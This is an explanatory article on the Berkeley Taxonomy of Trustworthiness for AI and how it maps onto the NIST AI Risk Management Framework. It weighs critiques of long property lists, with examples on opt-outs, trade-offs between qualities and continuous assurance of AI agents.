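# The Berkeley Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

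## The NIST framework and the gap it left

Jessica Newman, director of the AI Security Initiative at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), published the white paper *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* on 26 January 2023. On the same day, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The paper names 150 properties of trustworthy AI and links them to stages in the life of an AI system and to parts of the framework. In *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Newman (2023) presented the paper as a supplement to the framework, and the paper is hard to understand without the framework.

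NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. Before the AI RMF, it had published frameworks for managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, and the AI RMF has much the same structure.

### The mandate and the drafts

Congress gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress also wanted common definitions for the aspects of trustworthiness. It named twelve, including explainability, safety, bias and ethics, but left the list open by adding "other properties" that AI systems share across sectors.

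The public work began with a request for information on 29 July 2021, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). NIST published a concept paper that December, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August, and held three workshops during the process. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Version 1.0 came out 25 days after the two-year deadline.

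NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance. It does not set a level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the organisation, the law and the use. It comes closest to a red line in a passage on unacceptable risk, which says that where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

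### The core and the Playbook

NIST divides the practical part of the framework, its core, into four functions, each function into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should achieve if it manages its AI risks well. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Core function | Categories | Subcategories | One subcategory, in part |
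|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Govern 2.3: "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Map 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Measure 2.1: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools" are on record |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Manage 2.3: the organisation has a procedure to "recover from a previously unknown risk" and follows it |

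Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. Under Govern, it would already have decided who is responsible for its AI systems and trained those people. Under Map, it would write down what the software is for, who will use it and who it could harm, then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it would test how accurate the rankings are and whether they disadvantage some groups, and check how closely the test conditions resemble real use. Under Manage, it would weigh the results, decide whether to launch, and give somebody the authority and the means to switch the software off if it goes wrong.

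NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and keep returning to all four functions as the system and its surroundings change. An organisation with few resources may use only some of the subcategories. Govern runs through the other three functions. In the first draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), it came last of the four, but by the second draft it had moved to the front. Newman thought its position in the final version was deliberate, because technical testing achieves little if nobody in the organisation is responsible for acting on the results.

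An outcome such as "risk tolerances are determined" gives a manager a goal but very little guidance on how to reach it. NIST therefore wrote a companion, the Playbook, which provides an explanation, suggested actions, documentation questions and further reading for each subcategory. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* explains that much of the material is repeated so that readers can use each category without searching through the others. The suggestions are voluntary, like the framework, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few as suit them. The draft Playbook of August 2022 covered only Govern and Map. NIST published the first complete version on 30 March 2023, two months after the framework.

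NIST also provided for profiles, which adapt the guidance to one sector, technology or use. Its examples include a hiring profile and a fair housing profile.

### The seven characteristics

Before presenting the framework's core, NIST describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines them largely by drawing on international standards.

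A *valid and reliable* system meets the requirements of its intended use and continues to do so without failure for a given time under given conditions. NIST includes accuracy in this category, along with robustness, which means maintaining performance when circumstances vary. A *safe* system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

A *secure and resilient* system prevents unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or at least fails gracefully. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something has gone wrong. Security includes resilience, along with the ability to avoid, guard against and respond to attacks. A system that recovers from every crash within minutes but lets any visitor copy its training data is resilient but not secure.

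An *accountable and transparent* system lets the people who interact with it get information about it and its outputs, and someone is responsible for what it does. NIST defines transparency but gives no comparable definition of accountability. It does note that accountability presupposes transparency, and that the relationship between accountability and risk differs across cultures, legal systems and sectors.

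An *explainable and interpretable* system lets people understand the mechanisms that produce an output (explainability) and what that output means given the system's purpose (interpretability). NIST distinguishes both from transparency, which can show what happened in the system. Explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user. For a rejected loan application, the "what" might be that an automated system turned it down using the applicant's bank records. The "how" would be an explanation of how the model combined those records into a score. The "why", which the applicant can act on, might be that their debts were too high for their income.

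A *privacy-enhanced* system protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, with values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control guiding its design. A system that is *fair, with harmful bias managed*, takes equality and equity into account by dealing with harmful bias and discrimination. In NIST's view, reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. For example, a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. NIST also distinguishes systemic bias, which can be present in institutions and datasets, from statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples, and from biases in human thinking. Any of these can occur without discriminatory intent.

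NIST's diagram places "valid and reliable" at the base because NIST considers it a necessary condition for trustworthiness. If a medical system gives wrong diagnoses, it hardly matters how well it protects patients' data. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside all the other characteristics because it relates to each of them. Part of NIST's reasoning is that without transparency, outsiders can hardly find out whether a system is accurate, secure or fair, even though transparency does not itself give a system those qualities.

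Chris McClean, commenting for the consultancy Avanade on the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), objected to treating these as characteristics of systems. He argued that people and organisations can be accountable but software cannot, and that privacy is a human right rather than a technical capability. The objection has some merit. NIST kept the terms, but it describes all seven characteristics as "socio-technical", meaning that they depend on people and institutions as well as code, and says that accountability and transparency extend to the system's external setting.

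### The lifecycle

When an organisation should attend to a characteristic, and who should do it, depends on how far along the system is. NIST adapted its picture of the AI lifecycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and put more weight on testing throughout. The figure in the August 2022 draft has seven stages, which the Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle* sets out together with the work that belongs to each:

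1. Plan and design: set down the system's purpose, assumptions and requirements.
2. Collect and process data: gather, check and clean the data, and document where they come from and what they contain.
3. Build and use the model: create or select algorithms and train them.
4. Verify and validate: test and calibrate the model and interpret its output.
5. Deploy: run a pilot, check that the system works with older ones and complies with the law, and evaluate users' experience.
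6. Operate and monitor: run the system and keep assessing its effects, intended or not.
7. Use or be affected: the stage of end users, affected communities and the public, who live with the results and may press for changes.

In version 1.0, NIST places "People & Planet" at the centre of the lifecycle figure, which is unusual for an engineering diagram because many of the people included never touch the system. NIST treats affected communities and advocacy groups as a separate audience that informs the developers and deployers who do most of the risk management. It also recommends that different people build and verify a model.

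The Center for Inclusive Change thought the seven stages work well when a buyer commissions a system and develops it jointly with the seller. But it thought the stages leave out much of what happens on the buyer's side, beginning with procurement, when the buyer buys a finished product such as a background-check system. Version 1.0 does describe procurement as a task in an appendix.

### What Berkeley asked for

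Newman signed UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, dated 28 September 2022, with Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Mark Nitzberg and Brandie Nonnecke, all then at Berkeley. It was the researchers' fourth submission to NIST on the framework.

The first draft of NIST's framework sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes, which Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* summarises. Technical characteristics, such as accuracy and robustness, were those that designers control directly and can generally measure with statistics. Socio-technical characteristics, such as privacy and safety, needed human judgment. Guiding principles were broader social norms, such as fairness and transparency. The boundaries were hard to defend, since "managing bias" was a socio-technical characteristic while fairness was a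 principle, and explainability and transparency were also in different classes. The Berkeley group called the split confusing and praised NIST for replacing it with a single list. They also welcomed NIST's acknowledgement that every item on the list involves human judgment. Even accuracy requires it, because somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

Their requests mostly concerned uses that a developer does not have in mind. They wanted organisations to look for "misuse/abuse cases" and for beneficial uses beyond the intended one when identifying a system's possible impacts. They objected to the draft's references to a system's "use" or "purpose" in the singular, which could lead organisations to overlook both opportunities and dangers in models such as GPT-3 that have many uses. They also asked NIST to have organisations measure and respond to all the risks they identify, not only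 "the most significant" ones.

The final text matched some of Berkeley's requests. Map 1.1 uses the plurals "intended purposes" and "potentially beneficial uses", and the passage on security now mentions "abuse or misuse", close to Berkeley's proposed wording. But Map 5.1, the subcategory on impacts where the group most wanted misuse to appear, still refers to "expected use" and does not mention misuse. Measure 1.1 starts with the most significant risks, and Manage 1.3 covers responses to those "deemed high priority". Many others also sent comments, so Berkeley may not be solely responsible for the changes that match its requests.

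### Where the characteristics and the core fail to meet

Version 1.0, which NIST is now revising, still had one weakness. It presents the characteristics and the core in separate parts, with few links between them. Newman pointed to two links: Govern 1.2, which has organisations integrate the characteristics into their policies and practices, and the category Measure 2, which has them evaluate systems for the characteristics. Subcategories 2.5 to 2.11 of Measure 2 each cover one of the seven characteristics. Measure 2.10, for example, covers privacy. Newman wrote that the relationships between the characteristics and the rest of the framework are "not explicitly defined or explored".

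In the framework's core, Measure 2.6 to 2.11 cover six of the characteristics, from safety to fairness, and in each NIST says that the organisation should evaluate them "as identified in the map function". Of the six, only privacy is named in any Map subcategory, and only as part of a sample requirement. Map includes no guidance on how to identify the security or fairness concerns that an organisation is later supposed to measure. A few other subcategories, such as Map 3.2 on the costs of errors, mention trustworthiness as a whole but don't distinguish between its characteristics.

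NIST acknowledged part of the problem in the roadmap that accompanied the framework. It listed guidance on the relationships among the characteristics as work still to do, and said that explainability and interpretability needed to be connected more directly to risk management. The Playbook is of limited help because NIST arranged its suggestions by subcategory, which suits readers who already know which subcategory to look up.

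Someone responsible for fairness would find Measure 2.11 at once. But Measure 3.3, on letting people report problems and appeal a system's decisions, also matters for fairness, and Map 4.1, on the risks of third-party data, may too. Neither mentions fairness, so that person would have to read all 72 subcategories and judge each one to find them.

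## How the taxonomy works and what it is for

Newman built the taxonomy to save readers most of the work of searching the NIST framework. A reader looks up a specific quality, such as the ability to opt out of an automated system, and finds the stage of work where it matters most and the numbered parts of the framework that may help with it. This account is based on Newman's article and contemporary descriptions of the paper.

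### How Newman made it

The work took a year. According to *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, Knowledgespeak's short notice of the paper's release, Newman drew on research papers, policy documents and extensive interviews. CLTC also held an expert workshop in July 2022.

Claude Baudoin, co-chair of an AI task force at the standards body OMG, described the paper's contents a day after it came out, in a forum reply to Roza's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness* (2023). It ran to 78 pages, with two appendices and 69 footnotes. Baudoin named four of the frameworks that Newman used:

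- the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI
- the EU AI Act
- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022)
- the AI RMF itself

Much of this material changed while Newman was working. The EU AI Act was still a proposal. NIST did not publish the single list of characteristics that Newman took as a starting point until August, after the July workshop, and the Blueprint followed in October. So Newman must have settled the taxonomy's final arrangement in the last few months of the project.

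The paper also connects its properties to international standards, including some from the OECD, the European Commission and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), as Knowledgespeak noted. A company that follows both European and NIST guidance could use a property as a common reference point.

### The case for it

A word like "fair" is too broad to show an engineer working on a hiring system whether to look at the training data, the application form or the appeals process. Newman therefore divided each characteristic into narrower properties and linked each property to a time to address it and a source of help.

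NIST's text supports this approach. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If so, overlooking one quality can undo good work on the others, and a team has reason to want a full inventory before it decides what to leave out. NIST also expects teams to leave some qualities out, since it says the characteristics rarely all apply in the same setting.

The argument for adding lifecycle stages is at least as good. NIST observes that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot see or control the other parts, and that early decisions about a system's purpose can change how it behaves later. A developer and a deployer may also understand the same characteristic differently. Privacy may mean gathering less data to the engineer who collects it, and answering requests to delete records to the operator two years later. General advice about privacy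 can easily reach either of them too late. Newman attached each property to a stage to try to bring it to people's attention while they could still act on it.

### From characteristic to subcategory

Newman started from a characteristic, such as "accountable and transparent", and named its properties. Newman then matched each property to the part of the lifecycle where it is "likely to be especially critical" and listed the relevant subcategories of the framework's core. Readers can then look up each subcategory in the Playbook.

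The wording allows a property to matter at other stages too. A team that tests a model's accuracy before launch still has to watch for errors afterwards, wherever the taxonomy lists accuracy. The last step depends on NIST, because a correct reference to a subcategory will not help the reader much if the Playbook contains little guidance on it.

Baudoin pictured the taxonomy as a grid, with the seven lifecycle stages along one side and eight headings along the other. Seven of the headings are NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the eighth is "responsible practice and use".

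Early in the framework, NIST names human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as the core concepts of responsible practice. But it treats responsible practice as something organisations and professionals do, not as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, so some questions don't clearly fit under any of the seven characteristics. One is whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for a purpose, which NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding. A system could have all seven characteristics and still be unnecessary. Another is environmental impact, which organisations assess under Measure 2.12 although none of the characteristics is about the environment.

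The eighth heading covers questions like these. It also partly answers Chris McClean's objection that people can be accountable but software cannot, since "practice and use" refers to what people do.

### What the numbers mean for a user

The taxonomy has 56 cells, one for each combination of seven lifecycle stages and eight headings. By Baudoin's count in the Roza thread, they hold 150 properties, an average of about 2.7 per cell. Some cells hold one property and many hold two to four, but one holds 26, or 17% of the total.

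For most cells, the taxonomy reduces 150 properties to a handful that a team could discuss in one meeting. A team whose work falls in the crowded cell still has 26 to consider and has to decide which to address first.

The number of properties in a cell is also a poor guide to its importance, because it depends partly on how finely a subject is divided. The 26 narrow properties in the crowded cell might have been written as five broad ones. This would distort a team's score if it were based on the share of properties the team had dealt with. A team that dealt with everything except ten cells holding one property each would score 93%, despite ignoring ten of the 56 combinations of stage and heading, while a team that neglected only the crowded cell would score 83%. Going through the grid cell by cell and asking what the team has done about each would avoid this distortion.

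### An example: the ability to opt out

Newman's article cites the ability to opt out as one example of an issue that the taxonomy covers and the AI RMF makes less explicit. Opting out belongs to the last of the Blueprint's five principles.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". That depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on keeping services accessible and protecting the public from especially harmful effects. The organisation using the system should tell people briefly and clearly that they can opt out and how. The human alternative should be timely and not unreasonably burdensome, and choosing it should not put people at a disadvantage. The organisation should also report who chooses the human alternative and how well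 it works. These recommendations were not binding, and the Office stated in a disclaimer that its document is not US government policy.

Opting out differs from appealing, which is covered separately under the same principle. The Blueprint describes an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human alternative was readily available, and many people could not get benefits. A right to appeal would have done little for applicants without a smartphone, because they could not get far enough to receive a decision.

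None of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories mentions opting out. A draft table that NIST released on the same day as the framework also supports Newman's point. It matches the seven characteristics with terms from the Blueprint and other documents, and it includes four of the Blueprint's five principles but omits the one on human alternatives.

The framework still offers some help to readers who want to provide an opt-out. The following tracing is an illustration, not the paper's entry for this property.

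| Subcategory | Outcome in the framework | Possible use for an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | The organisation documents the types of users "along with their expectations" | Decide whether people would expect a human alternative, and who could not use the system |
| Manage 2.1 | It considers "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" | Design the human route |
| Govern 3.2 | It defines roles for people who work with or oversee AI | Decide who staffs the human route |
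| Measure 3.3 | People can "report problems and appeal system outcomes" | Record requests to opt out together with complaints and appeals |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans include "appeal and override" | Keep the human route working after launch |
| Manage 2.4 | It can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use | Move everyone to the human route if the system fails |

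Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1 look like the best matches, but both mainly concern what happens once the system is running. For Measure 3.3, NIST suggests that organisations analyse the type, rate and results of appeals and measure whether people know they can give feedback. An organisation could easily count opt-out requests in the same way. Findings from Measure 3.3 then feed into Manage 4.1. NIST's Playbook page *Manage* suggests nine actions for Manage 4.1, including regular monitoring, simulated attacks and sharing information about errors, but none of them explains how to run an appeal or an opt-out.

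Manage 2.1 comes closer to the idea of a human alternative. NIST suggests a process for considering non-automated or partly automated methods. But each organisation makes that choice for everyone, as it does when it switches off a failing system under Manage 2.4. Neither subcategory lets a person opt out of a system that is working as intended.

In the Colorado case, Map 1.1 and Manage 2.1 would have been the most useful, because the state could have found the problem during planning. It would have had to ask which applicants had no smartphone and what other route they could take. With only Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1, it would probably have learned about the problem from people who had already gone without benefits. This is a good reason to attach the property to an early stage and to look beyond the subcategories whose wording seems closest.

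Newman is therefore right that the AI RMF makes opting out less explicit, and if anything understates the difference. The Blueprint describes what the public should be able to expect, while the AI RMF describes what an organisation should do about its risks. The parts of the framework referenced under "opt out" help with planning, staffing and monitoring, but readers will need the Blueprint to learn what a good opt-out looks like.

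### Who would use it

Newman suggested that teams could use the taxonomy to assess how they deal with the properties at each phase of the lifecycle. A team collecting data for hiring software, for example, would turn to that stage, go through the eight headings and ask what it had done about each property. It would repeat this with a different set of properties when testing the model, and again at launch. A summary in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* likewise says that the taxonomy's connection to "actual product cycles and workflows" supports usability.

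The team would still have to decide which properties apply. NIST does not intend the Playbook as a checklist, so a list of references to it can hardly be one either. Newman claims only that the paper "may serve as a tool" for such assessments.

The other intended user is a specialist who knows the subject but not the framework. Newman's example is a researcher in usability or accessibility who wants to find the most important subcategories quickly. In the framework's core, the word "accessibility" appears only in the title of the category Govern 3, which is about the organisation's workforce. Its two subcategories cover diverse teams and the roles of people who oversee AI, but not whether, for example, a blind applicant can complete a form.

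A researcher who searched the core for "accessibility" would miss the relevant outcomes, because they don't use the word. Map 1.2 calls for people with experience of users' needs to help establish the system's context. Under Measure 2.2, evaluations that involve human subjects should represent the relevant population, which for a public service includes people with disabilities. Measure 3.3 is also relevant, because people who cannot use the system need a way to report the problem. NIST's Playbook entry for this outcome includes a question on whether the organisation has dealt with usability problems, and lists a paper on disability perspectives in algorithmic fairness as further reading.

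## Does a longer list of properties make AI more trustworthy?

The taxonomy saves researchers some time in finding the right subcategories, but an AI system becomes more trustworthy only if somebody acts on what they find. Several authors doubt that long lists of qualities lead to the right actions. They write about such frameworks in general, not about Newman's paper, so readers have to judge from the taxonomy's design how far each doubt applies to it.

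### Properties that conflict

NIST warns that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", partly because improving one often makes another worse. Making a system easier to interpret can weaken privacy, and organisations may have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that people can interpret. When data are sparse, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness. For example, if a hospital has records of only forty patients with a rare disease and adds random noise so that nobody can identify them, its model may make less accurate predictions for those patients.

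Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not what to do about it, which NIST says depends on the values at stake. The organisation should decide openly and be able to justify its choice.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, treats trustworthiness as "compositional and context-dependent": it has parts, but the right mix varies. Steinle, who works at the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, took the published scores of eight language models on eight qualities from a benchmark called DecodingTrust. To get a total for each model, Steinle multiplied each score *x* by a weight *w* for the importance of that quality and added up the results:

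*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈

The weights add up to 100%. Two of the weightings produced these totals for three of the models:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each of three kinds of robustness, 8% for each other quality | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| 30% for avoiding toxic output, 10% for each other quality | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 |

Each model has the same scores in both rows, but a different model wins in each. Although these models are long out of date, the arithmetic would work the same way with new ones.

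Few people can say exactly what weights they would use. Steinle therefore drew thousands of random sets of weights and rated each model by how often it ranked first. Users can adjust the draws to favour the qualities they care about. On a second benchmark, TrustLLM, without any such adjustment, GPT-4 ranked first in 44.9% of draws, and only five of the 21 models ranked first in any draw. The rating is relative, so a model's rating can fall just because a similar model is added to the comparison.

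A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. Robustness does not make a system that leaks medical records acceptable. Steinle accepts that some settings impose hard limits, such as intrusion detection, where an alarm that goes off too late is useless however accurate it is. Increasing some qualities can even cause harm. For example, attackers can use a model's explanations to recover private data or copy the model.

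A list is still useful because a team cannot weigh privacy against accuracy if nobody has thought about privacy, and Steinle's method needs a list of qualities before anyone can set the weights. But the taxonomy's grid could hide some conflicts. It separates properties by characteristic, so a privacy property and an accuracy property that conflict will usually be in different cells. A team that works through the grid cell by cell could deal sensibly with each property and never notice the conflict. The team would need to add a step at the end of every lifecycle stage to check which of that stage's properties conflict.

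### Naming a quality and testing for it

Listing "accurate" as a property doesn't specify how accurate a system has to be or how to check. Researchers often leave out these details too. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025. They found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that helped to explain or measure it.

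In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Verification here means confirming with objective evidence that a system has a given quality, and validation means confirming this under real conditions of use. Five of the other nine papers relied on surveys. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, but safety in only three.

Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a state of mind, while trustworthiness is whatever in the system justifies it. Researchers who ask users how much they trust a chatbot, or count how often users follow its advice, are measuring trust but not trustworthiness, since users may trust a fluent chatbot that is often wrong.

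Mehrotra and colleagues' other main concern is who gets to define trustworthiness, which they call "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". With hiring software, for instance, employers may care most about efficiency, while applicants want fairness and an explanation if they are rejected. Companies that sell AI also have little commercial reason to tell users about its weaknesses. Mehrotra and colleagues fear organisations will treat regulations as a checklist, meet the formal requirements and feel safer than they should.

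The review covers two conferences where Western institutions are strongly represented, and it shows what researchers publish, not what companies test. Compliance also has some value, according to the review, because it can win a budget for responsible AI work when money and attention are short. The review suggests using compliance frameworks as "practical starting points", which is close to what Newman had in mind. Its question about power is harder to answer. The grid includes a stage for people affected by AI, but that doesn't mean those people helped choose the properties.

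Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, built testing into their list from the start. Their catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, first came out in German in 2021 and runs to more than 160 pages. It has only six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each has one or more risk areas, and a developer or auditor follows four steps:

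1. Analyse the risks that the system poses in each dimension.
2. Set objectives, measurable ones if possible, that would show that the risks are under control.
3. List the measures taken over the system's lifecycle to meet those objectives.
4. Argue from the evidence that the system meets them, taking account of trade-offs such as security against transparency.

The same word on a list of properties, such as "accurate", can lead to different requirements for different uses. In machine translation, the BLEU score rates how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, where mistakes can do more harm.

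Not every quality has such a convenient measure. Fairness, for example, can be quantified in many ways, and Poretschkin and colleagues say that somebody has to choose the criteria and thresholds case by case. The catalogue still relies on human judgment, but it makes people write that judgment down as a criterion that others can check.

In the taxonomy, testing comes later, if at all. Newman's references point readers to NIST's subcategories, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment. A team could combine the two approaches by taking a property from the taxonomy, such as the ability to opt out, and following the Fraunhofer steps to set an objective for it. The objective might be that 95% of people who opt out reach a human within two working days. Without steps like these, the team wouldn't know whether its system has the property.

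### Systems that keep changing

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that audits that review documents at a single point in time cannot keep up with AI agents. Agents use other software, start copies of themselves and may behave differently from one run to the next. Some exist for only seconds, so an auditor who arrives later has nothing to examine. The paper cites cybersecurity, where organisations faced a similar problem and moved from periodic checklists towards continuous monitoring.

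To see whether AI assurance was ready for the same change, Lupo and colleagues screened about 19,000 records and selected thirteen frameworks, including NIST's but not Newman's taxonomy. They rated each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, on how it collects evidence from running systems, and on auditing. Level 4 meant the framework could support continuous assurance. A framework got credit only for what it spelled out, so advice to keep a register of risks counted for less than a specification of what the register must contain.

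None of the thirteen frameworks reached level 4 on all three. The NIST framework belongs to a group that did fairly well on governance, at level 2 or 3, but got 0 for auditing, because NIST does not explain how to turn measurements into an audit verdict. Some more technical frameworks reached level 3 or 4 for collecting evidence but generally got 0 for governance, because they had no thresholds for interpreting the evidence.

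Lupo and colleagues then rated their own framework, TAIP, at level 4 on the scale they had designed, so the rating is weak evidence that TAIP works. NIST's zero is also a less serious criticism than it appears, because NIST did not set out to write an audit procedure. Still, the gap they describe is real, since an organisation can follow NIST's guidance carefully and have no rule for deciding whether its system passed.

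Under TAIP, an organisation starts with a claim, such as that a system protects privacy, and breaks it down into objectives. It links each objective to evidence from the running system and compares the evidence with a threshold, which gives a pass or a fail. The organisation repeats the process on a schedule or whenever something changes, and can combine the results for one system or for hundreds. The TAIP paper illustrates the method by applying one of Australia's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

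Newman's defenders can fairly reply that the taxonomy is useful beyond a single review, because it includes a stage for operating and monitoring a system. NIST likewise says that organisations often assess the validity and reliability of deployed systems through ongoing testing or monitoring. This reply is less convincing for agents that exist for seconds. A team that sees a property listed under monitoring knows to keep checking it, but not how often or with what data, and the team can't meet to discuss every agent.

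A better reply is that Lupo and colleagues designed TAIP to separate the checklist from the method of checking, so organisations can run the same method with different checklists. Somebody still has to write the checklist, and the taxonomy could supply some of the entries, but its other properties would not fit. Software can calculate an error rate from logs every hour, but it can't determine from them whether AI was the right tool for the job.

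### How many properties, and properties of what

Another MITRE project suggests that 150 properties may be more than anyone needs. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, reviewed about 50 documents and focused on the ten most comprehensive. They merged different terms for the same idea and separated ideas that a document had bundled together, as NIST does with security and resilience. They ended up with 11 categories and 66 specific needs, less than half the number of properties in Newman's paper.

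Even 66 overstates the variety. "Transparent" appears in seven of the 11 categories and "reliable" in three, and counting each name once leaves 50. An earlier review that Ward and colleagues discuss identified 47 principles in 36 documents. These totals, like the number of properties in a cell of the grid, depend on how finely each team divided the subject, so there is no correct number that Newman could have exceeded.

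However, a longer list also creates more chances for confusion. Ward and colleagues found that frameworks often use the same terms inconsistently, and sometimes define two terms by reference to each other. They warn that engineers, managers and affected communities may then work towards different goals without realising it. A list of 66 needs contains 2,145 pairs that might overlap or conflict, while a list of 150 properties contains 11,175. The grid means most readers don't need the full list, but whoever maintains the taxonomy has to keep all 150 properties distinct.

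A more fundamental doubt is whether properties are the right thing to count. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government about generative AI in software engineering. The interviews took place in March and April 2026. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that a system is trustworthy, and the researchers identified four approaches.

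| Approach | Basis for trust | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Good results in use, with feedback | An airline crew-planning company keeps measuring outcomes |
| Engineering | Staged tests and risk analysis | A consultant divides a "one-button" underwater vehicle into about 250 parts to work through |
| Statistical | Variation within agreed limits | A defence architect lets AI agents retry until the answer is within a margin of error |
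| Containment | Restrictions around a model that nobody trusts | A government platform never shows the model raw personal data |

Bosch and colleagues then described organisations along eight dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how the organisation checks its work, and how well staff keep up their own skills. Each dimension has five levels, but a higher level is not necessarily better. For example, an automotive team and the crew-planning company were at broadly similar levels on the technical dimensions. The automotive team was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, while the crew planners could find and correct mistakes during use. The same level of checking might therefore be enough for the planners but far too little for the car.

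Bosch and colleagues think what matters is whether the AI's authority matches the organisation's safeguards. Too much authority exposes the organisation to risks it cannot control, while too little means it pays for safeguards it doesn't need. They present this as a hypothesis that others have yet to test, and they refuse to reduce the eight dimensions to one score.

The interviews also provide a good argument for long lists. Fairness, bias and effects on society did not come up as main concerns, and the researchers left them out of their model. A framework based only on these interviews would omit one of NIST's seven characteristics. The sample may explain part of this, since most interviewees had technical roles and few worked in law or compliance. But people in technical roles build the systems and are the most likely to need a reminder of these concerns.

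### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that context matters and that somebody has to make the hard choices, but they disagree about what usually goes wrong. A longer list helps if teams overlook important qualities, which they may do, since fairness didn't come up in the interviews. It does little if teams know what matters but don't test for it, which is closer to what Mehrotra and colleagues found among researchers. Both problems probably occur, but neither study followed teams using a list, so they don't show which is more common.

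People also disagree about whether partial compliance is a step forward or a false comfort. This probably depends on how an organisation uses the completed list. If managers use it to assign work, people will find gaps in it as they do that work, but if managers show it to customers as proof, they have a reason not to look for gaps.

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether trustworthiness can be described one property at a time. Newman assumes it can, provided each property is listed with the lifecycle stage at which it matters most. Bosch and colleagues think a team also needs to know how much the AI may do without asking anyone, which they could not learn from a longer list than the current 150 properties.

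## Uptake since 2023 and the revision of the NIST framework

As of December 2026, nearly four years after Newman published the taxonomy, no organisation was known to have reported using it, and there was no known test of its effect. NIST has begun to revise the framework whose numbered parts the taxonomy refers to, so some of those references may soon be out of date.

### Reception

Claude Baudoin gave the fullest response, in the Roza thread a day after publication. Baudoin called the paper "a really important piece of work", especially for readers who follow the AI RMF but also for those concerned with the ethics of AI. Baudoin warned that its length, appendices and footnotes made it "not for the faint of heart", but was glad that anyone could read it without paying or signing in.

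Baudoin worked on AI standards and recommended the paper in a discussion about the framework, so the praise is a sign of interest from outside Berkeley. But it was a first impression from looking through the paper that day, and Baudoin did not describe trying the taxonomy on a system. The warning about length matters because the taxonomy is supposed to save people time. Even a reader who needs only one cell of the grid has to learn how the grid works first.

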